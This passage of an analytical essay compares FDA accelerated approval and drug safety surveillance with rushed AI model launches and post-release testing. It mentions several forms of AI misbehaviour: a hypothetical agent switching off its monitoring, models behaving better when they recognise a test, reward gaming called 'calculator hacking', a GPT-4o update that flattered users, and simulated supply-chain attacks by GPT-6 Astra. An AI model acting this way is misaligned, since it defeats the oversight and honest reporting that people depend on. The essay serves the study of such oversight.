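The fast routes exist for serious illnesses, so they take in sicker patients and newer types of drug. Both could lead to more safety problems even if the shorter review did not. The mix of diseases seems unlikely to explain the higher rate of safety events for accelerated approval. Cancer drugs are often toxic and make up more than 80% of accelerated approvals, but in Downing's study the drugs for cancer and blood diseases had the fewest safety events. Fricker, reporting on the study for a cancer news service, gives their rate as 21.4%, against 60% for psychiatric drugs. Novelty remains a possible explanation, as does cancer doctors' higher tolerance for side effects, which may keep some harms from leading to warnings.

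The number of known harms also depends on how hard people look for them, and they look harder at some drugs than at others. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, examined the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning, and half of those first actions came within 2.2 years. For 13 of the drugs, the FDA had told the company to include safety analyses in the trials it still had to run. Twelve of those 13 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and her colleagues think that looking for harm helped to find it, although the FDA may have asked for the analyses because it was already worried about those drugs. Their other figures fit the first explanation. The FDA added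 new warnings to 26 of the 33 drugs whose benefit the companies eventually confirmed, but to only 3 of the 11 that left the market. The drugs with confirmed benefit presumably had more users and were studied more.

The study has no comparison group of cancer drugs that went through ordinary approval, so the 69% cannot show that accelerated approval is riskier. It does suggest that incident counts can mislead. A developer that monitors its model closely will record more incidents than a careless rival with an equally faulty model, so ranking the two by incident count will make the more careful developer look worse.

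Detection can't explain everything, though. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, from July 2026, compares early and later reports of the same cancer drug trials, so the type of drug stays constant. Early reports tended to understate how much more harmful a drug was than its comparator, and more follow-up revealed harm that had been there to find. The paper proposes a safety update after a set amount of use instead of a set number of months. This would suit AI models well, since one model may handle more conversations in a week than another does in a year.

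### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced priority vouchers that offer a much shorter review to drugs that serve national goals, such as affordable prices or manufacturing in the United States. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months for review and promises the usual standards of safety and effectiveness. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal. It also cites a Reuters report, which the health department denies, that the FDA has now shelved the programme.

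CSPI, which wants the programme closed, calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the voucher was awarded. This interval can be shorter or longer than the review itself, because a company may file its application before or after the award. One cancer drug was approved three days after its voucher was awarded.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether voucher drugs cause more harm, and it is too early for a good one. The first approval came in December 2025, and the cancer drugs in Mooghali's study typically went two years before their first safety action. Twelve drugs are also too few to show a difference. At the rates in Carpenter's corrected figures, we would expect about two severe problems among 12 rushed drugs and fewer than one among 12 others. The voucher drugs are also an odd mixture. They include a long-established antibiotic and a higher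 dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, whose risks doctors already knew, and at least nine of the 22 were already in other special programmes.

The early evidence is about the reviews themselves. FDA scientists delayed two of them over safety and efficacy concerns, including a patient's death, according to a summary of Reuters' *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (2026). The delays are reassuring because they show that reviewers could still slow down. But The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reports that officials told some staff working on an obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine quoted in the same article, doubts that the FDA can do its usual detailed review in one or two months.

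### Less time to review, or less to review

Deadlines and vouchers shorten officials' review of trials the company has already finished, whereas accelerated approval lets the company sell the drug with less evidence, however long the review takes.

A rushed model launch mostly resembles the FDA's accelerated approval of a drug. Outside evaluators run the experiments themselves rather than reading a finished file of results, so one week of access instead of four produces less evidence, and sometimes none, as with Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6. A rushed launch is worse in one way, since the FDA still reads the smaller file and can refuse approval.

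Yet the last days before a launch also resemble a hurried review. The developer has to interpret its results, adjust its filters and write the system card, much as the FDA has to settle a drug's label. If Carpenter and his co-authors are right that the harm from deadlines arises at this stage, the safeguards and published advice deserve as much suspicion after a rushed launch as the model does. OpenAI's late fix to GPT-5.5's cyber protections, which the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test, is an example of what to check first.

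How much the missing evidence matters is uncertain. The analysis in Pink Sheet found that drugs with less safety data before approval generally did not have more safety events afterwards. Companies may run small trials where they expect few surprises, or moderately larger trials may still miss rare harms. In either case, extra testing before release may not reduce incidents proportionally.

### Testing time and AI incidents

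No published study appears to have linked the time spent testing AI models to the incidents that followed. Individual cases, such as the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI compressed its evaluation of GPT-4o into a week, can't show what longer testing would have found. In the Raine case, the testing method may have mattered more than the time, since another month of testing with single questions would not have revealed how GPT-4o behaved in long conversations.

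The argument for closer monitoring doesn't depend on such a study, because shorter testing also leaves the developer less certain how often a model fails. If a tester runs a model 3,000 times and sees no failure, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 (with 95% confidence). After only 300 runs without a failure, the limit is one in 100. The two models may be equally safe, but in a million similar uses the first could fail up to about 1,000 times and the second up to about 10,000.

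Finding out whether rushed models do more harm requires data that developers mostly keep private. A study would need to know which version was tested before each release, and how many staff hours and test runs were spent on each risk. It would need dated incidents, each tied to a particular version and graded for severity by someone who did not know how long the testing took. It would also need the amount of use, since a model with a hundred times the users will have more incidents, and some measure of how hard each developer looked for incidents. It would have to account for each model's capabilities too, because developers may test their most capable models longest and those models may also cause the most harm, which would make longer testing appear to increase harm.

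Too few releases have known testing times for researchers to compare how many rushed and unrushed models had a serious incident. Researchers would need about 140 rushed releases and 140 others to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Carpenter's, 15% against 5%, but public records give outside testing times for perhaps a dozen. Rates of smaller failures per million conversations would be far more informative, and a developer that runs its own model can measure them.

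Researchers could also borrow Cohen and his colleagues' approach by looking for launches rushed for reasons unrelated to the model. If rivals' announcements often shift launch dates, as the Raines allege happened with GPT-4o, researchers could compare models that lost testing time this way with the same developers' other releases.

Finishing the tests would provide the quickest evidence. Cohen and his colleagues suggest that regulators put some drugs approved in busy periods through a second review. Similarly, the developer of a rushed model could give evaluators the weeks of testing they missed, using the version released to the public at launch, and publish what they find. Researchers could then count the serious faults that only the longer test found, without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

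## Setting the tests that are still owed after launch

A drug company that uses accelerated approval owes the FDA a confirmatory trial. A developer that rushes a launch could similarly owe post-release tests, the safety tests it left undone at launch and must finish by a set date. Drug companies have been making such promises since 1992. Most eventually kept them, though many were late. Companies that began the trial before approval finished much sooner.

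### How well drug companies kept their promise

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers the 344 accelerated approvals the FDA granted from June 1992 to December 2024. The group, which supports the programme, counts each use of a drug separately, because one drug may get early approval for several diseases. Companies had confirmed the benefit of 189 uses (just under 55%), which then received full approval. Another 45 (13%) had lost their approval, and 110 (32%) were still open.

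Of the 110 open cases, the FDA had granted 87 within the previous five years, so only 23 had gone longer than that without a result. About four in five of the 234 uses with a result succeeded.

Age is a poor measure of lateness, though, since each trial has its own completion date. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, which found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had trials past their original completion date.

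Cancer drugs have the best-studied record. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, 30 had lost approval and 34 were still open. Full approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. These medians leave out the 34 open cases, so the typical wait is probably longer.

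Unfinished trials may also make the trend look better than it is. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. If those dates refer to when the FDA first approved each drug, part of the fall appears only because the later average leaves out drugs whose trials are unfinished. For example, a drug approved in 2021 whose trial takes eight years isn't counted yet.

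### What the finished trials found

A company can finish its trial without learning whether the drug helps patients in the way they care about. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the full approvals in Tibau's study showed that patients lived longer. Thirty-five trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. Tibau told the medical news site Healio that most confirmatory trials still rely on surrogate endpoints (*Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’*).

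Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe a similar result for cancer drugs that the FDA gave early approval between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth. Of those that later received full approval, a third had not been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality. Some of these may still lengthen life, because patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which can hide a survival benefit.

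A developer would make the same mistake if it ran more single-question tests on a chatbot whose users talk to it for hours.

Until a trial finishes, patients may be taking a drug that does nothing for them. RAPS's *Study: Certain cancer drugs saw widespread use before accelerated approval withdrawal* describes research on 4,342 patients with five kinds of advanced cancer. Three drugs had early approval for these cancers, but the companies selling them withdrew those uses when the trials failed. The median time between approval and withdrawal was 46 months. In that time, doctors chose one of the drugs for 1,361 (26.1%) of the treatments they started.

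Doctors started using the drugs less even before the withdrawals. They chose them for 35.5% of new treatments before the negative results were published and 15.7% afterwards. Publication therefore probably caused much of the drop, but it wasn't enough by itself to end the drugs' use. In stomach cancer, the share after publication was still 38.6%.

### Why the trials ran late

A company that already sells a drug has little reason to finish the trial quickly, because success only lets it keep selling the drug and failure may end sales. Tibau and colleagues found that uses with low-rated early evidence took a median of 3.8 years to reach full approval, compared with 2.4 years for the others. Drugs that carried a black-box warning took 4.6 years instead of 2.9. A more innocent explanation for these delays is that a small benefit takes a larger and longer trial to detect. Either way, a delay is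 a bad sign for the drug, and Tibau and colleagues advise patients and doctors to treat it as a warning.

Recruitment is also harder once a drug is on sale, because patients can get it from their own doctor, whereas in a trial they may be assigned to the comparison group. It is harder still when the disease is rare. Fewer than 150 Americans are living with Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart. The small company that makes a drug for it had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial with money it would raise only after approval.

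For a long time companies also had little to fear from the FDA. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the agency withdrew six approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since then. Sarepta Therapeutics won accelerated approval in 2016 for Exondys 51, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The company missed the deadline for confirming the benefit and still sells the drug. Trials of its similar drugs also ran late.

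The FDA sometimes weakened its own standards. Exondys 51 is meant to restore the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin would need to reach at least 10% of its normal level to predict a benefit, but the agency approved the drug on a level below 1%. In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed 24 drugs and found problems with three. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers, and for two it had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. Two of the three are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial of the third is late.

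These cases show how an agency under pressure can change a pass mark after seeing the results. But they are only three of the 24 in the sample, which the inspector chose to look for problems like those with Aduhelm.

### What the 2022 reform changed

The most important of the FDA's new powers is to require that a trial be under way before approval. The agency later explained that this means the trial must have a realistic completion date, the company must show progress towards it, and the first patients must have enrolled. Companies can get an exemption only in limited circumstances. They must also report progress twice as often as before.

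The best evidence for an early start comes from Tibau's study. Companies had already begun the trial for 81 of the 102 uses when the FDA granted accelerated approval. Those uses took a median of 2.8 years to reach full approval, compared with 5.6 years for the other 21. Part of that gap exists because a trial that starts a year later will tend to finish a year later. Companies may also start early when they have more faith in the drug. The reform will therefore probably save less time than the comparison suggests.

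It is too soon to measure the effect directly, because half of the successful cancer trials took more than three years. Friends of Cancer Research reports that the expected completion time for open trials has been falling, but that figure is based on the companies' own projections. Drug makers interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues mostly welcomed the rule because patients are easier to recruit before a drug goes on sale. The FDA doesn't always insist on the rule. When it approved the Barth syndrome drug in September 2025, the company had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients.

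### Terms for testing a released model

Testing a released model should be much quicker than testing a drug, because evaluators don't have to recruit patients and can run many copies of the model at once if the developer allows it. A developer therefore has few excuses for taking years. But it has the same incentive to delay as a drug company, so the terms need to be firm on the day of the launch.

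The developer would start from its record of what it didn't test and turn each gap into a question that a test can answer. "More cyber testing" is too vague, so the developer could instead ask whether an expert can get past the filters on the public version within two weeks. Some tests should never be left until after launch. If a failure could help someone start an epidemic, the developer has to test for it before launch, because a result that arrives a month later may be too late.

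Each test also needs a named tester from outside the company. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that the developers had run 68% of them. Developers also fund some of the outside groups that evaluate their models. A paid tester can still do honest work, but the plan should disclose the payment and give the tester the right to publish the results.

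The plan should also cover evaluators' access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. For example, SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, received several versions of the same OpenAI model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A version with no biological safeguards showed what the model could do. One without the outer filters showed what the model itself would refuse, and the versions with every safeguard showed what the public would get. An evaluator with only the fully safeguarded versions could not tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind a good filter.

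The method and the pass mark have to be fixed before anyone sees results. Exondys 51 and Elevidys, another Sarepta drug for the same disease, both show why. Patients who took Elevidys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial failed on its main measure. The FDA gave the drug full approval anyway, partly because some secondary measures had improved. That decision may have been defensible, since parents of children with the disease argued that those improvements mattered to them. The equivalent in safety testing would be a developer choosing its most flattering results after launch.

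The FDA's definition of "under way" applies to AI testing with little change. By launch day the tester should have a working connection to the model, a finished test design and some completed runs. The developer should publish the plan with the system card, and the tester should publish the result by the due date whether it is good or bad.

The last term to set is what happens if the model fails a test or the test is late. A drug company gets the whole market at once, so it has little to gain from finishing the tests it still owes. An AI developer could instead hold back part of its product until the model passes. OpenAI already does something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it offers the version that refuses fewer hacking requests only to approved security professionals. If the restriction stays until the tester reports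 a pass, a late test keeps it in place just as a failed one does, and nobody has to prove that the delay was deliberate.

No regulator can currently impose such terms on AI developers as the FDA can on drug makers, so a developer would have to accept them voluntarily or because large customers demanded them. Developers that fear losing ground to rivals may refuse to hold anything back. They could still publish the questions to be tested, who will test them and by what date, so that outsiders could at least see when a test was overdue.

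### Three days of testing instead of twenty

Suppose a developer launches an AI agent on Monday 1 March 2027. The outside evaluator has had it for three working days, and the published standard is 20, so the developer owes 17 more. If the evaluator continues without a break, it will finish testing on Tuesday 23 March. With another week to write up the results, the publication date is 30 March.

One open question is whether the agent ever switches off its monitoring software when that software gets in the way of a task. At 150 runs a day, the evaluator has made 450 runs in three days and seen no failure, which suggests with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 150. The developer and the evaluator agree on a stricter pass mark of one in 1,000, which requires 3,000 runs without a failure. The remaining 2,550 runs would take exactly the 17 missing days.

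The first 450 runs count only if the public received the version that was tested. If the developer changed the model in the last days before launch, the evaluator has to start again and needs all 20 days. The runs must also differ from one another, because 3,000 repeats of one scenario give very little evidence about others.

A pass mark this strict will sometimes fail a good model. An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 3,000. The plan could therefore allow a second chance. If the agent fails exactly once, the evaluator would make 1,750 more runs, and the agent would pass if it didn't fail again. This makes the test slightly more lenient, since an agent whose true rate is one in 1,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. That may be acceptable, but the two sides should agree to it beforehand, because a developer that can ask for another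 round whenever it dislikes a result will eventually get almost any model through.

The full plan might have three entries:

| Question left open at launch | Pass mark | Result due | Restriction until the agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent switch off its monitoring? | No failure in 3,000 varied runs | 30 March | A person must approve any change to system settings. |
| Do the filters against hacking hold in the public version? | No complete bypass in 80 hours of expert attempts | 30 March | Only vetted security firms can use the hacking tools. |
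| Do the agent's answers to people in distress stay safe in long conversations? | Unsafe answers no more than 1 percentage point more common after 50 turns than after one | 13 April | The agent ends long conversations about self-harm by putting the user in touch with a person. |

The numbers are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to judge whether 80 hours is enough. The third test is due later because someone has to write and grade long conversations, which takes longer than automated runs.

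### When a new model arrives before the tests are finished

A drug stays on sale for years, so a three-year trial usually ends while patients are still taking it, but an AI model may have a successor within weeks. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, noted that Gemini 4 Neon, released on the 18th, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, had topped the company's ranking on 28 October. If Google had owed 17 working days of tests on Carbon, starting from that date, the tests would have ended on 20 November, two days after Neon came out.

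Some developers leave more time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about 50 working days apart, which is almost three times the 17 days needed for the tests. The old model also stays in use for a while after a new one is released, since other companies may have built products on it. As long as many people still use the old model, the developer has a good reason to finish testing it.

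Evidence from 2026 supports testing each member of a model family separately, even though testing one and applying the result to its relatives would save effort. SecureBio asked models for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, even with the outer filters switched off, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. A pass for GPT-6 Astra would not have revealed this.

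Two checkpoints of the same model can differ in capability. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint, which did better at cyber-attacks and became the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks.

A failure is more likely to carry over to a new model than a pass. The new model probably learned from similar data and methods, so if the old one switched off its monitoring, the developer should assume the new one has the same fault until a test shows otherwise. Evaluators could also reuse the old test, which would reduce the work in the second round.

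It is better to transfer the unfinished tests to the successor, but a developer that releases a model every three weeks could then reset the deadline each time and never finish a test. The successor should therefore inherit the original due date as well as the questions. In the example of the March launch, if a new version came out on 15 March, the result on the monitoring question would still be due by 30 March. If the evaluator needed more runs a day to meet that date, the developer would have to provide them. A developer could also agree not to rush a second launch while tests from the first are overdue. The FDA had no such rule for Sarepta, which received several accelerated approvals while its confirmatory trials fell behind.

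Outside evaluators need to keep their access after launch for any of this to work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies frequently update their systems without letting outside assessors examine the changes. Continuous access would let an evaluator run automated tests on every version and save its experts' time for the larger changes.

### The December 2026 cyber results

The UK AI Security Institute's latest cyber tests show what testers can learn in a few days. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in the institute's earlier simulations, the designers left no weak route for the model to find. They spent five months building Zero Energy and meant it to stay difficult for some time.

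GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before.

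The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, using a version it had access to from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model on the 17th, and the results became public two weeks later. It is less clear when the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for almost three months when the results appeared.

Four days were enough here because the model succeeded. A handful of successful break-ins proves that a model can do it, especially when the testers have spent months preparing, but a few days of failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Long tasks also limit how many attempts fit into a short testing period. The median attempt took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with three days and one copy of GPT-6 Astra could usually finish only one.

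The results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, but they give little evidence about the risk from the public version. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the tests ran with cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards for launch. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team that could notice an intruder and respond. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, roughly what an attacker with a foothold in the network would have.

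The obvious remaining test is therefore to have skilled people try to get around the public version's safeguards. The institute's next version of Zero Energy will separate breaking in from moving around once inside, which should remove the doubt about the foothold. Keeping the old version too would help, since a new model's score on a changed test can't be compared with its predecessor's score on the old one.

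Another finding about GPT-6 Astra became public only after its launch. On 29 September, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported on tests in which the model created fake identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects. By then, customers had been deciding for almost four weeks whether to use the model. If the launch plan had included a publication date, they would at least have known that a result was coming.

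### Whether developers act on what testers find

Publishing a bad result doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes the problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and testing organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. In these reports, 179 results pointed to a significant risk in an identifiable model or developer. For 154 of them (86%), the paper found no public sign of a specific and proportionate response from the company. Out of a slightly larger set of 211 findings, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, and only one led to binding action.

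A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular fix and credited the outside finding, so the 86% is not the share of problems that companies ignored. Developers may fix faults quietly, either to avoid embarrassment or to avoid telling attackers where to look.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how such a fix can happen. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported the missing refusals in its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. With the outer filters off, the updated model refused every request in the same test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Under the Belfer Center's rules, a fix like this would count only if OpenAI itself described it and credited SecureBio.

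The case also suggests a reason to start post-release tests before launch. SecureBio found the problem in only five working days, and OpenAI could correct it before any customer had the model. After launch, the same correction might have broken products other companies had built, and OpenAI would have had to admit a fault in something it was already selling.

For tests that finish after launch, the Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to the results, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those used to regulate food, drugs and aircraft. In the March example, the developer could have ten working days after a failed test to publish what it has changed. It could withhold technical details that would help attackers. The evaluator would then retest the corrected version, and the restriction would stay in place until it passed.

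## Watching how the model behaves in use

Post-release tests cover only what someone thought to put in the plan. Users will try far more things than that, so the developer also has to search everyday use for harm without waiting for someone to report it.

### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

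(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that fails more often than 3/n would show at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
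| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

No evaluator makes 30 million runs, but a model with 10 million uses a day gets through that many in three days.

The rule assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real use and that the tester notices every failure, and neither is quite true. If the model fails mostly in long conversations and the test leaves them out, the real failure rate can be far above 3/n. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. But if the testers chose unusually hard questions, the real rate is probably lower.

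Developers can use a small test to forecast risk at a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question many times and measured how often it gave a harmful answer, even when it nearly always refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, so they could use 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But they assumed that users ask the same kinds of question as the testers and that attackers don't adapt, so a developer still has to check the forecast against real use.

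### How drug regulators look for harm

Doctors' and patients' reports of harm leave out everyone who took a drug without trouble, so they don't show how often harm occurs. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could measure this. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009 and has run in full since 2016. It uses records that health insurers and hospitals already keep, which show who received which drug and who later received which diagnosis. The records stay where they are. The FDA sends every insurer the same computer program, and each insurer runs it on its own data and returns the totals.

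The blood thinner dabigatran was an early case. After it went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency used the Sentinel pilot to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older drug, and found no more bleeding with dabigatran. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding from a new drug than from one they had prescribed for decades. The comparison was crude, though, because the two groups differed. When the FDA later studied more than 134,000 Medicare patients and adjusted for such differences, it found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran, but less bleeding in the brain, fewer strokes and fewer deaths.

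Sentinel can only find harms that lead to a medical visit and a correct diagnosis. To find other harms, researchers set up a registry, enrolling people who take a drug or have a condition and following them. A North American registry of pregnant women with epilepsy found major malformations in about 11% of babies exposed to valproate, compared with about 3% of those exposed to other epilepsy drugs. A registry costs more per patient than Sentinel and covers far fewer people, but researchers can decide what to measure.

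European regulators monitor every medicine more closely when it is new. Since 2013, the leaflets of most new medicines have carried a black triangle, normally for five years, as a request for doctors and patients to report any suspected side effect. The company must also send regulators periodic safety reports with an estimate of how many people have used the drug. The standard schedule is every six months for the first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. This schedule would suit a rushed model launch well if developers measured the intervals in weeks instead of months.

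Regulators have been much less strict about AI products used in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can begin by sending a small share of its traffic to the new model. With 1% of 10 million daily uses, the new model would handle 100,000 a day. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses would then turn up about ten times on the first day, while 99% of traffic still went to the old model. A one-in-a-million failure would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once only after 30 days, and few developers would wait that long.

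The developer has all the data from a staged release, but it has to look at the right part. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users and mostly measured whether they were pleased. They seemed to like it, and the company went ahead with the release even though some of its own testers felt that something was slightly off. It reversed the update within days because the model was flattering people and endorsing bad ideas.

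A developer that releases a model first to vetted security firms or favoured customers will learn about ordinary faults but very little about what attackers will do. A trial of a few days also won't reveal harms that build up over weeks, such as dependence on a chatbot.

### Reviewing samples of conversations

Developers use other models to check conversations because there are too many for people to read. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of how OpenAI does this. The researchers took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and removed details that could identify users. A model then checked the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving the user about which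 tools ChatGPT had used.

That is an average of 325,000 conversations per release. By the rule of three, a fault that never appears in a sample of that size probably affects fewer than one conversation in 100,000. At 10 million uses a day, that could still mean up to 100 cases daily.

The review of GPT-5.4 shows why a developer should keep measuring how often a model misbehaves after launch. "Calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process, first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 35.2. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be 3,520 cases a day instead of the forecast 170.

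Automated reviewers make mistakes, and when the fault they look for is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 80% of those but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of 10 million conversations, it will correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. People therefore have to check a sample of the flagged conversations before anyone publishes a rate. They should also check some unflagged ones to learn what the reviewer misses.

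Reviewing logs also shows how many people are exposed to a risk. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users, that was over a million people a week. The figure helps a developer decide which safeguards to test first. Developers also search the reasoning models write before answering, though that reasoning is becoming a less dependable source.

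### Comparing the new version with the old one

A rate of 30 unsafe answers per 100,000 means little without a comparison. The previous model is the natural choice, as warfarin was for dabigatran, but the comparison can mislead in the same way if the two models have different users or tasks. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions may have caused some of this variation. A simple before-and-after comparison could easily blame a new model for a change in its users, or miss a real fault.

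It is better to run the old and new models at the same time and assign conversations to them at random. Suppose the old model gives 20 unsafe answers per 100,000 conversations and the new one gives 30. The developer would need about 390,000 conversations with each model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each model handles 100,000 conversations a day, that takes about four days.

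OpenAI's method compares a new model with the old one before launch. Researchers take real conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. For faults whose rate later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst errors arose mainly because the simulated conditions, including the tools the model could call, did not match the real ones.

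Dolin and colleagues write about diagnostic and other predictive models, not chatbots. They recommend deciding in advance how large a decline matters, then testing whether the decline exceeds that threshold. They also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. A chatbot's developer could similarly compare results by language or conversation length. Comparing two versions in these ways will not reveal a fault that both share.

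### Repeating a fixed set of tests

A developer can also put the same questions to the model every day. If it refused 98% of a set of dangerous requests on Monday and 80% on Tuesday, something has changed. Perhaps a filter stopped working or the model was given new standing instructions. Anyone with access to the model can run this test, including outside evaluators and deployers, without reading users' conversations.

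Fixed tests are much worse than simulated conversations at predicting how often a model will misbehave in real use. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For faults whose rate changed by at least half, results on those prompts predicted the direction of change only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for simulated conversations. Test prompts can also leak into the training data of later models, so an evaluator needs to keep some of them secret. Fixed tests can still reveal problems, but a good score is poor evidence that the model is safe.

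### What deployers and outside researchers can see

Stein and colleagues point out that companies that build applications receive their users' data. The company running the model handles this data too, but its customers often expect it not to look at it. A deployer can also see results that the developer cannot, such as whether an agent refunded the wrong customer.

A deployer can do some of its own testing before it switches to a new model. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents, in which a batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed attempts to use tools and a faulty set-up. But they used stand-ins that returned invented replies for any tool that could change something, such as a customer's order, so only live use could reveal failures caused by real actions. After a rushed launch, a developer could ask its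 largest deployers to count such failures by model version and share the totals, alongside any individual incidents they report.

Outside researchers usually have neither set of records. Some use public collections such as WildChat, which contains conversations people agreed to share in return for free chatbot access. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat and got weaker but still useful forecasts, so outsiders could make rough comparisons between companies. However, people who agree to publish their chats are unlikely to be typical, and they probably leave out the most sensitive ones.

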